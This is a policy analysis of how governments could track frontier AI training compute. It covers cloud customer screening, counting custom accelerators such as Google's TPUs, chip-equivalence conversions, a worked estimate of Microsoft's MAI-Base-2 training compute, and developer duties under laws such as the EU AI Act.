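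Cloud companies probably already know a fair amount about their biggest customers. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a 2026 article in Issues in Science and Technology by a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, argues that this informal knowledge cannot replace a duty to verify customers and report on them. It cites Shenzhen University's use of Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud, which Reuters journalists discovered by reading Chinese procurement documents.

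The university is a foreign customer, so the case doesn't prove that American customers need checking. It is still useful because the university is not an obscure shell company. The documents named it, yet American officials apparently had no routine way of hearing about the chips.

### The complaint that renters carry the burden

A rule that covered only rented machines would treat OpenAI and Google differently for training models of the same size. The extra paperwork would be minor, but OpenAI would also have to reveal its plans to suppliers that compete with it, and it might be unable to leave one it distrusted. The OECD reports that cloud customers often face technical, contractual and financial obstacles when they try to switch providers.

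Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argue that the United States benefits when developers rent computing power, because it can exercise control through the cloud. They advise making any controls as undisruptive as possible. A rule that inconveniences only renters gives them one more reason to buy their own machines, and the rule no longer covers them once they do. Feldgoise and Dohmen similarly warn that imposing reporting duties only on American cloud companies could send foreign developers to suppliers elsewhere.

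Heim and colleagues expect their measures to have little impact on competition, because the measures would apply only to customers running workloads that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A company also seems unlikely to build a data centre just to avoid the paperwork. These are good answers to the concern about cost, but they don't address what a rival learns from the records, and that information is more sensitive for a large run than for a small one.

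Another reply is that owners would pay too, since Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX would need staff and lawyers to do the screening. But they could pass on at least some of that cost to the customers they screen, and Meta, which has no tenants to screen, would pay nothing.

A more drastic option is to split the companies up. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator proposes a law that would stop a company from owning both a cloud business and AI models that depend on it, and would forbid the separated companies from sharing staff or directors. Google's AI lab would then have to buy computing power from an independent company, which could screen and meter it like any other customer. But the draft law defines a cloud company as one that offers cloud services to others, so it would not cover Meta unless Meta opened a cloud business. Google might also try to keep some data centres for its own lab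 when it gave up the rest. The proposal is mainly about competition, and it would be a very large intervention if officials only wanted to learn about training runs.

The same paper describes a milder option, neutrality rules, which would bar cloud companies from favouring some customers over similar ones or using a customer's private data to copy its products. OpenAI would have less to fear from a supplier that is also a rival, but officials would know no more about Google's own training runs.

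Screening everyone and screening no one would both treat renters and owners alike, so the choice depends on the purpose of the screening, not on the complaint about fairness.

### Three aims that need different information

Export-control enforcement aims to keep restricted foreign organisations from using advanced American chips. Screening Google or Anthropic as a customer does almost nothing for this aim, because neither is restricted. The useful check is the one these companies carry out on their own customers. Heim and Egan recommended using customer screening to cut off particular organisations, such as those on the Entity List, Commerce's export blacklist, instead of whole countries. SpaceX is relevant here because it rents computing capacity to others. The only thing worth asking a known developer about its own training is whether it is doing the work for someone else.

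Early warning means learning that a much more capable model is coming while there is still time to prepare. Well-known developers are the most likely to train such a model, so exempting them from every duty would undermine early warning. Officials need to know when a training run will start and how much compute it will use, and later how the model performed in tests, and checking a developer's identity doesn't provide this information.

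Heim and Egan expected to get this from American companies' own reports on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harmful things, rather than from customer checks on those companies. Biden's order required the reports. Customer checks would add a warning if an organisation from a country of concern ordered a record amount of compute. When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the reporting requirement ended, and even on paper only the customer checks remained.

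A few months before that, the Biden administration had tried to make the reports routine. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a mandatory scheme for leading developers and cloud companies in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would notify BIS every quarter of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, including their plans for the next six months. BIS would then send them further questions. According to Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, the developers' reports would cover the model's development, ownership and cybersecurity.

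The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, thought that BIS had not justified quarterly reports and suggested annual ones. Annual reports would be too slow for early warning. Microsoft pre-trained MAI-Base-2 in 38 days, so a company could start and finish several runs of that length between two reports. An annual report would give early warning only if it also covered the year ahead, and companies may not know their plans that far in advance.

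Screening helps least with model safety. A supplier cannot tell from its records of chip-hours whether a model helps people make weapons or whether anyone tested it. Feldgoise and Dohmen point out that the harm a model causes depends largely on how people use it, and that criminals had already used Llama 2, which Meta released openly, without training anything. They also describe a developer that trains a model repeatedly, passing the compute threshold each time. The model might show no worrying abilities after the first round but develop them by the last, so an official who looked only at the first alert would be falsely reassured.

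Screening could help with safety if suppliers withheld chips from developers that had not followed required safety practices, but that works only for rented machines. For in-house training, the company's own employees may be a better source of information. Future of Life Institute's *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* asked BIS for a confidential way for workers at covered companies to share information. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed a voluntary way for staff and third parties to do so.

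### Whom to exempt, and on what condition

A workable rule of thumb is to exempt a domestic developer from identity checks if officials can already establish who owns and controls it, and only while it reports its large training runs to the government. Being well known does not show who owns a developer. SpaceX publishes accounts because its shares trade publicly, but a private start-up can be well known and still have investors whom outsiders cannot identify.

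Before the run starts, the developer should report the start date, the planned compute, the site, the legal entity doing the training and any outside organisation that will receive the model. Because a company can name a subsidiary as the developer, as Microsoft did in Ireland, the exemption should list the subsidiaries it covers. The developer should send the same report whether it rents or owns the machines, which removes most of the unfairness to renters.

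The exemption should end if the company changes hands, sublets its compute, starts training models for outsiders without saying so, or fails to report a run. An exempt company should always have to check its own tenants. Suppliers should also still keep usage records for exempt customers so that officials can test the reports against them.

Under this rule, Google could skip the company documents when Anthropic rents its TPUs, but it would still count the chip-hours. If Anthropic stopped reporting, Google would have to start the full check. Google would have to give the government the same report on Gemini, but it trains Gemini on its own computers, so no supplier could start a check if Google stopped reporting. The duty to report therefore needs its own penalty.

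## Counting accelerators that were never sold

An official who doubts Google's report on a Gemini run needs evidence from another source, and one option is to count the company's accelerators. A company can't train a model on accelerators it doesn't have, so a reliable count sets an upper limit on what it could have trained.

Accelerators are easiest to count when they are sold. Nvidia keeps an invoice for each sale, the buyer records the purchase in its accounts, and the government may have issued an export licence if the chips went abroad. The chips often pass through server makers before reaching the buyer, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-ownership data explains, but this only adds steps to the paper trail.

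A TPU that Google uses itself leaves no such trail, because Google designs the chip, has it made, and installs it in its own data centre without selling it to an outside customer. Each company involved keeps records of its own work, but those records were never meant to show who owns how much computing power, and the American screening measures don't require them.

### From design to data centre

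Google designs the architecture of the TPU. Broadcom, an American chip company, works out the physical layout and manages the supply, including placing the manufacturing orders. Google then buys the chips from Broadcom, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data. The TPUs are therefore technically sold, and Broadcom's invoices are probably the best single record of how many Google gets. Amazon does more of this work in-house. Its subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs the Trainium chips with help from two outside firms, Marvell and Alchip.

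An official counting these accelerators would not have to ask many companies. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) estimates that Broadcom and Marvell have roughly 95% of the market for helping other companies design custom AI chips. Marvell has worked on Microsoft's Maia chip.

TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, makes the custom processors for all the big American cloud companies on silicon discs called wafers. It knows how many wafers it has processed for each design and how many working processors they yielded. Its orders for the TPU come from Broadcom, so it doesn't need to know which data centres the chips will go to.

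An accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory, which is very fast memory right next to the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and each has records of what it shipped and to whom. Every TPU of a given version has the same amount of memory, so these records could provide a second count of the chips, if someone knew how much of the memory was still in a warehouse.

**Packaging.** The processor and memory are then joined into one unit, mostly by TSMC. This is the first step that yields a finished accelerator to count, so packaging records come closest to a register of production. Financial analysts already use what they can learn about this step. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging capacity to forecast that it would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year, which fits well with the total Amazon later disclosed. But outsiders have to estimate the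 number of processors per wafer, the share that work and the memory per chip from public specifications and analysts' reports, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components acknowledges.

Server manufacturers mount the chips on boards and build the boards into racks with power supplies and network equipment. Their test logs and shipping papers identify individual machines and where they went. If the racks are imported into the United States, the importer has to file a customs entry, so the government has one record of these chips. The entry gives a value and a broad product category, which would not normally distinguish a new TPU from other computer hardware.

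When Google installs accelerators, it decides where each rack goes, switches it on and assigns it to a team. Only Google has records of these steps, and they are the only records in the supply chain that could show whether DeepMind was using the chips. They also show how many chips are running. Epoch AI estimates in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that only about 69% of the accelerators Google owned at the end of 2025 were running, because new chips take six weeks to six months to get into service.

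Nvidia's GPUs go through most of the same steps, often in the same TSMC factories. The difference is that Nvidia then sells the chips to a separate company, which keeps its own accounts and has its own reasons to count them correctly.

### What outside researchers can estimate

Google does not publish how many TPUs it has, so Epoch AI estimates the number from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 financial year, and its executives have said custom accelerators make up 65% to 70% of that revenue, or about $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Broadcom's other large customer was Meta, which reported paying it about $987 million. That leaves roughly $7 billion to $7.5 billion from Google. For 2025, a similar calculation gives $12 billion to $13 billion.

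To convert the money into a number of chips, Epoch AI estimates the price of each TPU version by adding up its likely production costs and then adding a profit margin of 50% to 65% for Broadcom. This gives about $12,000 for the v7 and $4,100 for the v6e. Epoch AI also estimates which versions Google was buying in each quarter, relying heavily on conversations with experts. It runs the calculation many times with different values for each uncertain input to produce a central estimate and a range.

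In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Google's TPUs at the end of 2025 matched the combined rated speed of 3.73 million Nvidia H100s, or 3.73 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% range of 3.07 million to 4.55 million. Google also had about 1.2 million H100e of Nvidia chips. Its total of about 5 million H100e was roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

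In February 2026 Amazon announced that it had "landed" 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, which could mean that they had been delivered or that they were running. Either way, they come to about 0.9 million H100e. Together, the TPUs and Trainium2 chips make up somewhat more than a fifth of the world's AI compute, and a count of Nvidia's sales would miss all of them.

These estimates have changed a lot. Before Amazon's announcement, Epoch AI thought there were about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. In a January 2026 data table in *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, it noted that it was "relatively confident" the total was above 2 million. It cut its estimate to 1.4 million in March, according to its *Changelog* (2026). In January it had also raised its estimate of TPU compute by 36%, mostly because experts persuaded it that Google had switched to newer versions sooner than it had assumed. Its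 estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only about 5%.

The estimates for Nvidia have been more accurate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and about 2.5 million. This isn't a fully independent test, since Epoch AI adjusted some of its price assumptions after seeing Huang's numbers, but errors of 8% and 15% are still much smaller than its error for Trainium2. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* accordingly expresses the most confidence in its Nvidia estimates and the least in its Trainium estimates.

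Even the range for TPUs is too wide for anyone to detect a false report with it. It spans about 1.5 million H100e, almost as much as the 1.58 million that Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind had for all its work at the end of 2025. Google could have hidden a very large training run inside that gap. The estimates show that Google can train at the frontier without buying GPUs, but not whether it did so in a particular month.

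Epoch AI leaves out the custom chips of Microsoft and Meta because it believes they produce far fewer than Google and Amazon do. Records of sales by Nvidia and AMD would cover most of the computing power that Microsoft and Meta own. The accelerators missing from sales records are therefore mostly Google's and, to a smaller extent, Amazon's.

### Chips for training and chips for running models

Counting all of a company's custom accelerators overstates its training capacity, because some are designed for inference. Microsoft's Maia 200 and Maia 300 are inference chips, so a large order for them would be stronger evidence of plans to run models cheaply than of Microsoft's next training run. The same is true of Amazon's Trainium3SR, despite its name.

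Google's chips are harder to sort. Epoch AI treats the v5p and v7 as training chips, and the v5e and v6e as chips designed mainly for inference. An official who counted only the training chips would find about 16% of the TPU compute that Epoch AI's January table records up to early November 2025. That count would leave out the v6e, which accounts for about two-thirds of the total. But Google announced in December 2024 that it had used the v6e, under the name Trillium, to train its flagship model, Gemini 2.0.

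Counting the whole stock as training capacity would overstate that capacity. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2026 that the company was using both TPUs and GPUs "mainly for serving our models", according to Network World's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers such as Anthropic.

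The better approach is to check which chips the developer named for a particular run. A chip designed for inference may be an unlikely choice for pre-training but can still do well in post-training.

### Converting TPUs into H100 equivalents and TPP

A chip count is a poor measure of computing power unless the version is known. Epoch AI estimates that Google received about 416,000 TPU v5e chips in the first quarter of 2024, equivalent in computing power to about 83,000 Nvidia H100s. For the third quarter of 2025, it estimates only about 51,000 TPU v7 chips, equivalent to about 119,500 H100s.

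To check the second figure and convert it to TPP, an analyst needs each chip's speed on 8-bit numbers. The v7 performs about 4,614 trillion operations per second, and the H100 performs 1,979 trillion.

1. Divide the two speeds: 4,614 ÷ 1,979 is about 2.33, so one v7 equals 2.33 H100s.
2. Multiply by the number of chips: 51,254 × 2.33 is about 119,500 H100e, using the unrounded ratio.
3. Multiply the speed by the number of bits to get the TPP of one chip: 4,614 × 8 = 36,912.
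4. Multiply that by the number of chips: 51,254 × 36,912 is about 1.89 billion TPP.

That is nearly 160 times the 12 million TPP at which the November 2026 rule on remote access begins to apply. About 325 of these chips would reach that threshold.

The result is imprecise because the chip count it starts from is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for that quarter is about 24,000 to 78,000 chips, or 56,000 to 183,000 H100 equivalents.

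The table gives the same conversions for other chips, using the speeds behind Epoch AI's figures.

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | H100 equivalents | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 15,832 | about 760 |
| TPU v5e | 393 | 0.20 | 3,144 | about 3,820 |
| TPU v5p | 918 | 0.46 | 7,344 | about 1,630 |
| TPU v6e | 1,836 | 0.93 | 14,688 | about 820 |
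| TPU v7 | 4,614 | 2.33 | 36,912 | about 325 |
| Trainium2 | 1,299 | 0.66 | 10,392 | about 1,150 |

The most likely error is mixing up number formats. Manufacturers sometimes advertise a chip's speed on 16-bit numbers and sometimes on 8-bit numbers, and the 8-bit speed is usually about twice the 16-bit speed. Dividing the v7's 8-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed would wrongly give 4.7 H100s per chip. TPP mostly avoids this problem because it multiplies speed by the number of bits, so the H100 has about the same TPP in either format.

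These figures are theoretical speeds, and chips with the same H100e can perform quite differently in practice because of their memory, software or connections to one another. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, the use that matters here.

### What changed when Google began selling TPUs

Until 2026, an outside company that wanted to use a TPU had to rent it from Google. In April Pichai said that Google would consider selling the chips, and by July its parent company, Alphabet, had made its first deliveries to customers' own data centres, without naming the customers. ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* lists three ways of making money from TPUs that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, described in September: renting them out through the cloud, selling them directly for use at a customer's site, as with Anthropic,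 and selling them through the joint venture with Blackstone.

In October Alphabet announced that Oracle would also offer TPUs. The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Google* (2026) describes this as the first time customers would have access to TPUs outside Google's infrastructure. But the article also dates the first outside deliveries to the second quarter, so the new development is probably that a competing cloud company will rent them out.

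TPU sales were small in 2026 but could become very large. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* quotes a Morgan Stanley forecast that Google would sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPU systems in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs provided about 1,000 H100e per megawatt at the end of 2025. At that rate, Google would sell about 300,000 H100e in the second half of 2026 and about 3.2 million in 2027, which is nearly the capacity of all the TPUs it owned at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more with the same power, so the true figures would probably be higher. For 2027, TD Cowen expects revenue of $62.5 billion and Wells Fargo expects $99 billion.

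When Google sells chips, there is now a seller, a buyer and a contract for an official to examine. Alphabet's accounts are beginning to reflect some of this, but they don't give a number of chips. Reuters' *Google's Nvidia chip challenge boosts cloud sales, crimps cash flow* reports that Alphabet doesn't publish its TPU revenue separately, but that its inventory now includes TPU systems it has built and not yet sold. The sales contracts are part of a $514 billion backlog of cloud orders, as Toyo Keizai's *半導体を売るために借金したグーグル親会社アルファベットの決算が映す｢AIビジネスの構造変化｣* explains, so an outsider can't separate them from ordinary cloud contracts.

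The seller is also not always clear. In April 2026 Epoch AI expected Broadcom to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic, while Kurian described Google as selling them. If some chips go straight from Broadcom to the customer, an official who asked only Google for its sales records could miss them.

Selling TPUs may make it harder to estimate how many Google keeps. Epoch AI has so far assigned every TPU to Google, which was reasonable when Google was the only company buying them from Broadcom. Now some of Broadcom's TPU revenue comes from chips that end up with Anthropic or Oracle. Epoch AI plans to revisit the assumption, but it will need to know how many chips Google sold to work out how many it kept.

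The sales could also make training runs harder to see. If Anthropic buys TPUs for its own data centre instead of renting them from Google, there is a record of the purchase, but Anthropic then trains in-house and no supplier meters its use of the chips. Oracle would still meter its customers' use of any TPUs it bought.

Google keeps most of its TPUs to use itself or rent out. Pichai told investors in July that Google's first priority was to allocate what it needed to compete at the frontier, and that sales would depend on what was left. The TPUs that train Gemini are therefore the least likely to appear in sales records.

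### The export rules that still apply

American export controls on chips depend on how fast a chip is and where it goes, so they can apply to chips that were never sold, including those Google designed for itself. Since October 2023 the main control has covered data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, along with some slower chips that have high performance for their size. Every chip in the table is above 4,800 except the v5e, which could still be covered because it is small.

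Google would need a licence to send a TPU v7 to China, just as Nvidia would for a GPU of the same speed. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that, under a policy introduced in 2026, companies that want to export Nvidia's H200 to China must also show that this won't reduce the supply available to American customers. TSMC makes chips for both Google and Nvidia, so an official checking such a claim would need to know how much of TSMC's capacity goes to TPUs.

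If Google moves its own TPUs to its own data centre in Singapore, it exports them without selling them. The November 2026 rule would then require the same monthly report to BIS as it would for Nvidia chips that Meta installed there. If Broadcom shipped the TPUs, then Broadcom, a separate company, would file the report. If Google shipped them itself, it would presumably have to file, although BIS may need to clarify whether a company can be its own supplier.

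The rule's limit on renting to Chinese companies also covers TPUs at Google's foreign sites, but not Google's own use of them there. None of these duties applies to a TPU that Google imports from Taiwan and installs in Iowa.

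## Estimating the compute of an in-house run, with a worked example

The number of accelerators a company has limits what it could have trained, but for the largest companies this limit is too high to be useful. The chips that Epoch AI attributes to Google DeepMind, about 1.58 million H100 equivalents, could perform roughly 10^27 FLOP in 38 days at a fifth of full speed, which is ten times the higher of the two main legal thresholds. To estimate the compute used to train one model, an analyst has to know how many chips worked on it, for how long, and at what fraction of their top speed.

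The calculation is a single multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × running time in seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It is always below 100%, because a chip spends part of its time waiting for data from its own memory or from other chips.

Developers rarely publish all four numbers. Google has not given the number of TPUs used to train Gemini 3 Pro, so an outsider can't begin the estimate. Microsoft has published enough about MAI-Base-2 to make it a good example of an in-house run.

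### The pre-training of MAI-Base-2

For MAI-Base-2, the chip count is 16,000 GB200 GPUs and the running time is 38 days. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* gives the same figures as Exame (2026), but this isn't independent confirmation, because both rely on Microsoft AI's post.

The peak speed comes from Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on the previous generation of models. Microsoft uses Nvidia's figure of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers for each GB200 GPU.

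1. Convert the time: 38 days × 86,400 seconds is about 3.28 million seconds.
2. Multiply the chips by their speed: 16,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 is 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second.
3. Multiply the two results: at full speed, the cluster would have performed about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.
4. Multiply by the utilisation.

The last step, estimating utilization, is the hardest because neither press account gives Microsoft's figure for the whole run. Analysts often assume 30% to 50%, which gives 3.9 × 10^25 to 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Lambda's *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques* puts most large training runs at 35% to 45%. Lambda rents out GPUs and claims to reach more than 60% with its own tuning, so it has some interest in reporting low utilization for other developers' runs.

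Utilization may have been lower, since Microsoft sustained only about 20% when it trained MAI-Base-1, the predecessor of MAI-Base-2. At that rate, MAI-Base-2 would have taken about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the usual range.

The 20% utilisation resulted from deliberate design choices. MAI-Base-1 is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text, and the chips have to exchange a lot of data to send each piece to the right parameters. Microsoft also set up its software so that repeating a run would give exactly the same model, and accepted some loss of speed. When it doubled the cluster from 4,096 to 8,192 GPUs and changed the model's design, utilisation fell from 22% to about 16%, and engineers then brought it back up to 20%.

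MAI-Base-2 used about twice as many chips again, which could have pushed utilisation down. But according to Le Monde Informatique, Microsoft raised the effective use of computing capacity in the mixture-of-experts layers from 24% to 35%. Those layers are only one part of the model, and the whole run also includes other work and waiting, so 35% is a reasonable upper guess for the run's utilisation. With 20% as the lower guess, the estimate is 2.6 × 10^25 to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

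The pre-training would have passed 10^26 FLOP only if the chips had averaged 76% of peak speed, which is very unlikely. It would have stayed under 10^25 only if they had averaged less than 8%. So if the other three numbers are right, an outsider can be confident that the pre-training falls between the two thresholds, despite the uncertainty about utilisation.

### Mistakes that double the answer

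The first thing to check is what Microsoft counted as a GB200. Nvidia uses the name for a "superchip" that combines two GPUs with an ordinary processor. If Microsoft used 16,000 superchips, it had 32,000 GPUs, and the usual range of 30% to 50% would give an estimate of 7.9 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26, which includes the 10^26 threshold.

Microsoft very probably meant single GPUs. Its report on MAI-Base-1 gives the 2.5 × 10^15 speed "per GB200 GPU" and describes using 64 GPUs in each rack and keeping some spare. Nvidia's GB200 rack holds 72 GPUs on 36 superchips, so 64 can only be a count of GPUs. Microsoft also rounds 8,192 to "8K" in that report, so the 16,000 might be 16,384, which would raise the estimate by only 2.4%.

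Mixing up number formats can cause a twofold error here, as it can when converting TPUs into H100 equivalents. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 with a mixture of formats, including 8-bit, but measured utilisation against the 16-bit speed. Its 20% figure therefore applies to the 16-bit speed of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, and multiplying it by the 8-bit speed would double the estimate. A company that measured the same work against the 8-bit speed would correctly report about 10%.

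Nvidia also advertises a higher speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. Ordinary training doesn't benefit from this, so the estimate should use the speed for "dense" operations.

The table shows how far these choices move the result for the same 38 days.

| What the analyst assumes | FLOP at full speed | At 20% | At 35% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 GPUs, 16-bit speed | 1.3 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
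| 16,000 GPUs, 8-bit speed | 2.6 × 10^26 | 5.3 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 16,000 superchips, 16-bit speed | 2.6 × 10^26 | 5.3 × 10^25 | 9.2 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 16,000 superchips, 8-bit speed | 5.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^26 |

The highest result is ten times the lowest. Only the top row fits Microsoft's published definitions, and an analyst who had read only the headline figures could have arrived at any of the other results.

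The estimate still has smaller errors. Microsoft's utilisation figure excludes operations that a chip repeats to save memory, so the chips did more arithmetic than the estimate includes. Microsoft also measures utilisation per training step, so the true total would be lower if the cluster spent any hours stopped for repairs.

### Counting operations from the size of the model

A second method ignores the chips and starts from the model. For each piece of training text, a computer makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, and then works out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four. The pieces are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. This gives a rule of thumb:

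training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by Magic, a start-up that trains its own models, uses the same measure. "Active" parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion total parameters but only about 80 billion active ones, so an analyst who used the total would overestimate the compute by a factor of about 35.

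The method is easiest to apply to MAI-Base-1, because Microsoft AI gives both numbers. The model has 34.7 billion active parameters, and Microsoft trained it on 30 trillion tokens in the main phase, so the estimate for that phase is about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Two shorter phases of "mid-training", which concentrated on science, maths and code, used another 3.55 trillion tokens and brought the total to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

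The two methods should roughly agree. At 20% utilisation, 8,192 GPUs would take about 18 days to perform the operations of the main phase. If Microsoft's scheduling records showed that the run had occupied the cluster for 50 days, an auditor would want to know what else the chips had been doing. The auditor would also have to check each phase separately, because the number of chips can change between phases. According to *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*, a set of Chinese reading notes on Microsoft's report, the final phase of mid-training used only 4,096 GPUs.

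Press accounts of MAI-Base-2 don't give the number of training tokens, so we can only use the rule to estimate that number from an assumed utilisation. At 20% utilisation, the chips could have processed about 55 trillion tokens, and at 35% about 96 trillion. The lower figure is less than twice the 30 trillion used for MAI-Base-1, which seems plausible for a larger successor. If Microsoft had used 30 trillion again, the compute would be 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP and the utilisation 11%, which is hard to believe after so much work on efficiency. At 50% utilisation, the model would have needed 137 trillion tokens, which is possible but would be a very large increase in data. The lower part of the range therefore seems more likely, but a published token count would remove most of the uncertainty.

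### Reinforcement learning with Rocket

The 38 days cover only pre-training. Microsoft then moved to reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards, for which it built its own software, called Rocket. According to Republic World's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI*, Rocket supports runs lasting several weeks or months on thousands of GPUs, and Microsoft is using it on MAI-Base-2.

Rocket is meant to make long runs less fragile. One part of the system generates the model's answers and another adjusts its parameters, and tiny differences between their arithmetic build up over time. In earlier runs at Microsoft, these differences sometimes caused the model's performance to collapse. Rocket keeps the two parts consistent. It also lets Microsoft replace failed machines or change the amount of computing power without starting again. This makes the run's compute harder for outsiders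 to estimate, because there may be no single number of chips to put into the formula.

Republic World gives neither the number of GPUs nor the length of the run, so the range of possible estimates is very wide. If "thousands of GPUs" for "weeks" means 4,000 GPUs for four weeks at 10% utilisation, the run would take about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the pre-training compute. If Microsoft used all 16,000 GPUs for 90 days at 20% utilisation, the run would take about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the pre-training. Including pre-training, the total for MAI-Base-2 is between about 2.9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The total grows for as long as Microsoft continues training, so a model could be below a threshold in October and above it by the new year.

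Legal definitions do count this stage, at least in broad terms. The EU's AI Act refers to the cumulative computation used for training, and its preamble includes fine-tuning before release. California's frontier AI law of 2025 explicitly includes reinforcement learning. The difficulty is in deciding which operations belong to it, and Microsoft's account of how it trained MAI-Thinking-1 shows several ways for the answer to vary:

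- **Answers nobody trained on.** The model first attempted each problem 16 times, and Microsoft dropped the problem if the success rate fell outside 5% to 80%. Otherwise the model made 128 attempts in all, each up to 128,000 tokens long, and Microsoft could still drop the problem afterwards. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. If Microsoft threw away half of the tokens, an estimate that ignored generation would be 40% too low.
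- **Specialist models.** Microsoft trained three separate models, for science and maths, for programming, and for helpfulness and safety. It then used their answers to train a single model, which went through a final round of reinforcement learning. A developer could claim that only the last steps counted towards the released model.
- **Failed runs.** When a run collapsed, Microsoft could train a fresh copy of the model on the answers from that run and carry on from there. The failed run had therefore contributed to the final model.

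Experiments are a clearer case. Before MAI-Base-1, Microsoft trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on the same number of tokens, using about two-thirds as much compute. That was a separate model, so its compute would presumably not count towards MAI-Base-1's total.

### Why the estimate is too rough near a threshold

With a good technical report, an outsider can estimate the compute of a run like the pre-training of MAI-Base-2 to within a factor of about two. Including reinforcement learning widens the range to a factor of almost four. This is precise enough to tell a frontier model from a small one and to show that MAI-Base-2 exceeded 10^25 FLOP, but not to show whether the finished model will exceed 10^26.

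MAI-Thinking-1 has the same problem at the lower threshold. Pre-training and mid-training MAI-Base-1 took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so reinforcement learning would have to add another 3 × 10^24 for the finished model to pass 10^25. At 20% utilisation, 4,096 GPUs would perform that many operations in about 17 days. Microsoft says reinforcement learning ran for thousands of steps, so the model may well have passed 10^25, but the answer could depend on whether the compute for the three specialists counts.

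Even a more exact compute figure would be an imperfect guide to what a model can do. By Microsoft's own measurements, MAI-Base-2 reaches the same results as DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model with 4.2 to 12.3 times fewer FLOP. If so, and if the pre-training took 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a developer using DeepSeek's methods would need between 1.1 × 10^26 and 3.2 × 10^26 to match it, which is over the higher threshold, while Microsoft was under it. Magic claims to have matched the same DeepSeek model with about 50 times fewer FLOP. Both companies tested how well their models predict text, before any post-training, and both have an interest in the result.

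Microsoft doesn't face most of this uncertainty because it knows how many tokens each stage processed and how many parameters were active. It should be able to calculate the total to within a few percent under whichever definition the law uses. An official whose own estimate is between about a third of a threshold and three times that threshold should ask Microsoft for the calculation, broken down by stage, with discarded answers and failed runs listed separately.

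## Applying the duties that fall on the developer, whoever owns the machines

Microsoft knows how much compute went into MAI-Base-2, but it has to tell a government only if a law requires it. The laws that come closest to requiring this put duties on the company that trains or releases a model, whoever owns the computers. Under these laws, Google has the same duties for a Gemini model trained on its own TPUs as Anthropic has for a Claude model trained on TPUs it rents from Google.

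In early December 2026, the European Union and California had laws in force that place duties on the developer, whoever owns the machines, and similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to start on 1 January 2027. The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary arrangements. To apply each law, an official needs to know whom it covers, what triggers the duty, what the developer must file and when, and what happens if the developer doesn't comply.

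### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers "providers" of general-purpose AI models. A provider is a company that develops such a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The company and its data centres can be anywhere in the world.

Every provider must keep technical documentation, including the compute and time used for training, and give it to the European Commission on request. The Act does not list the owner of the machines among the required details. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but the Act's duties still apply to both.

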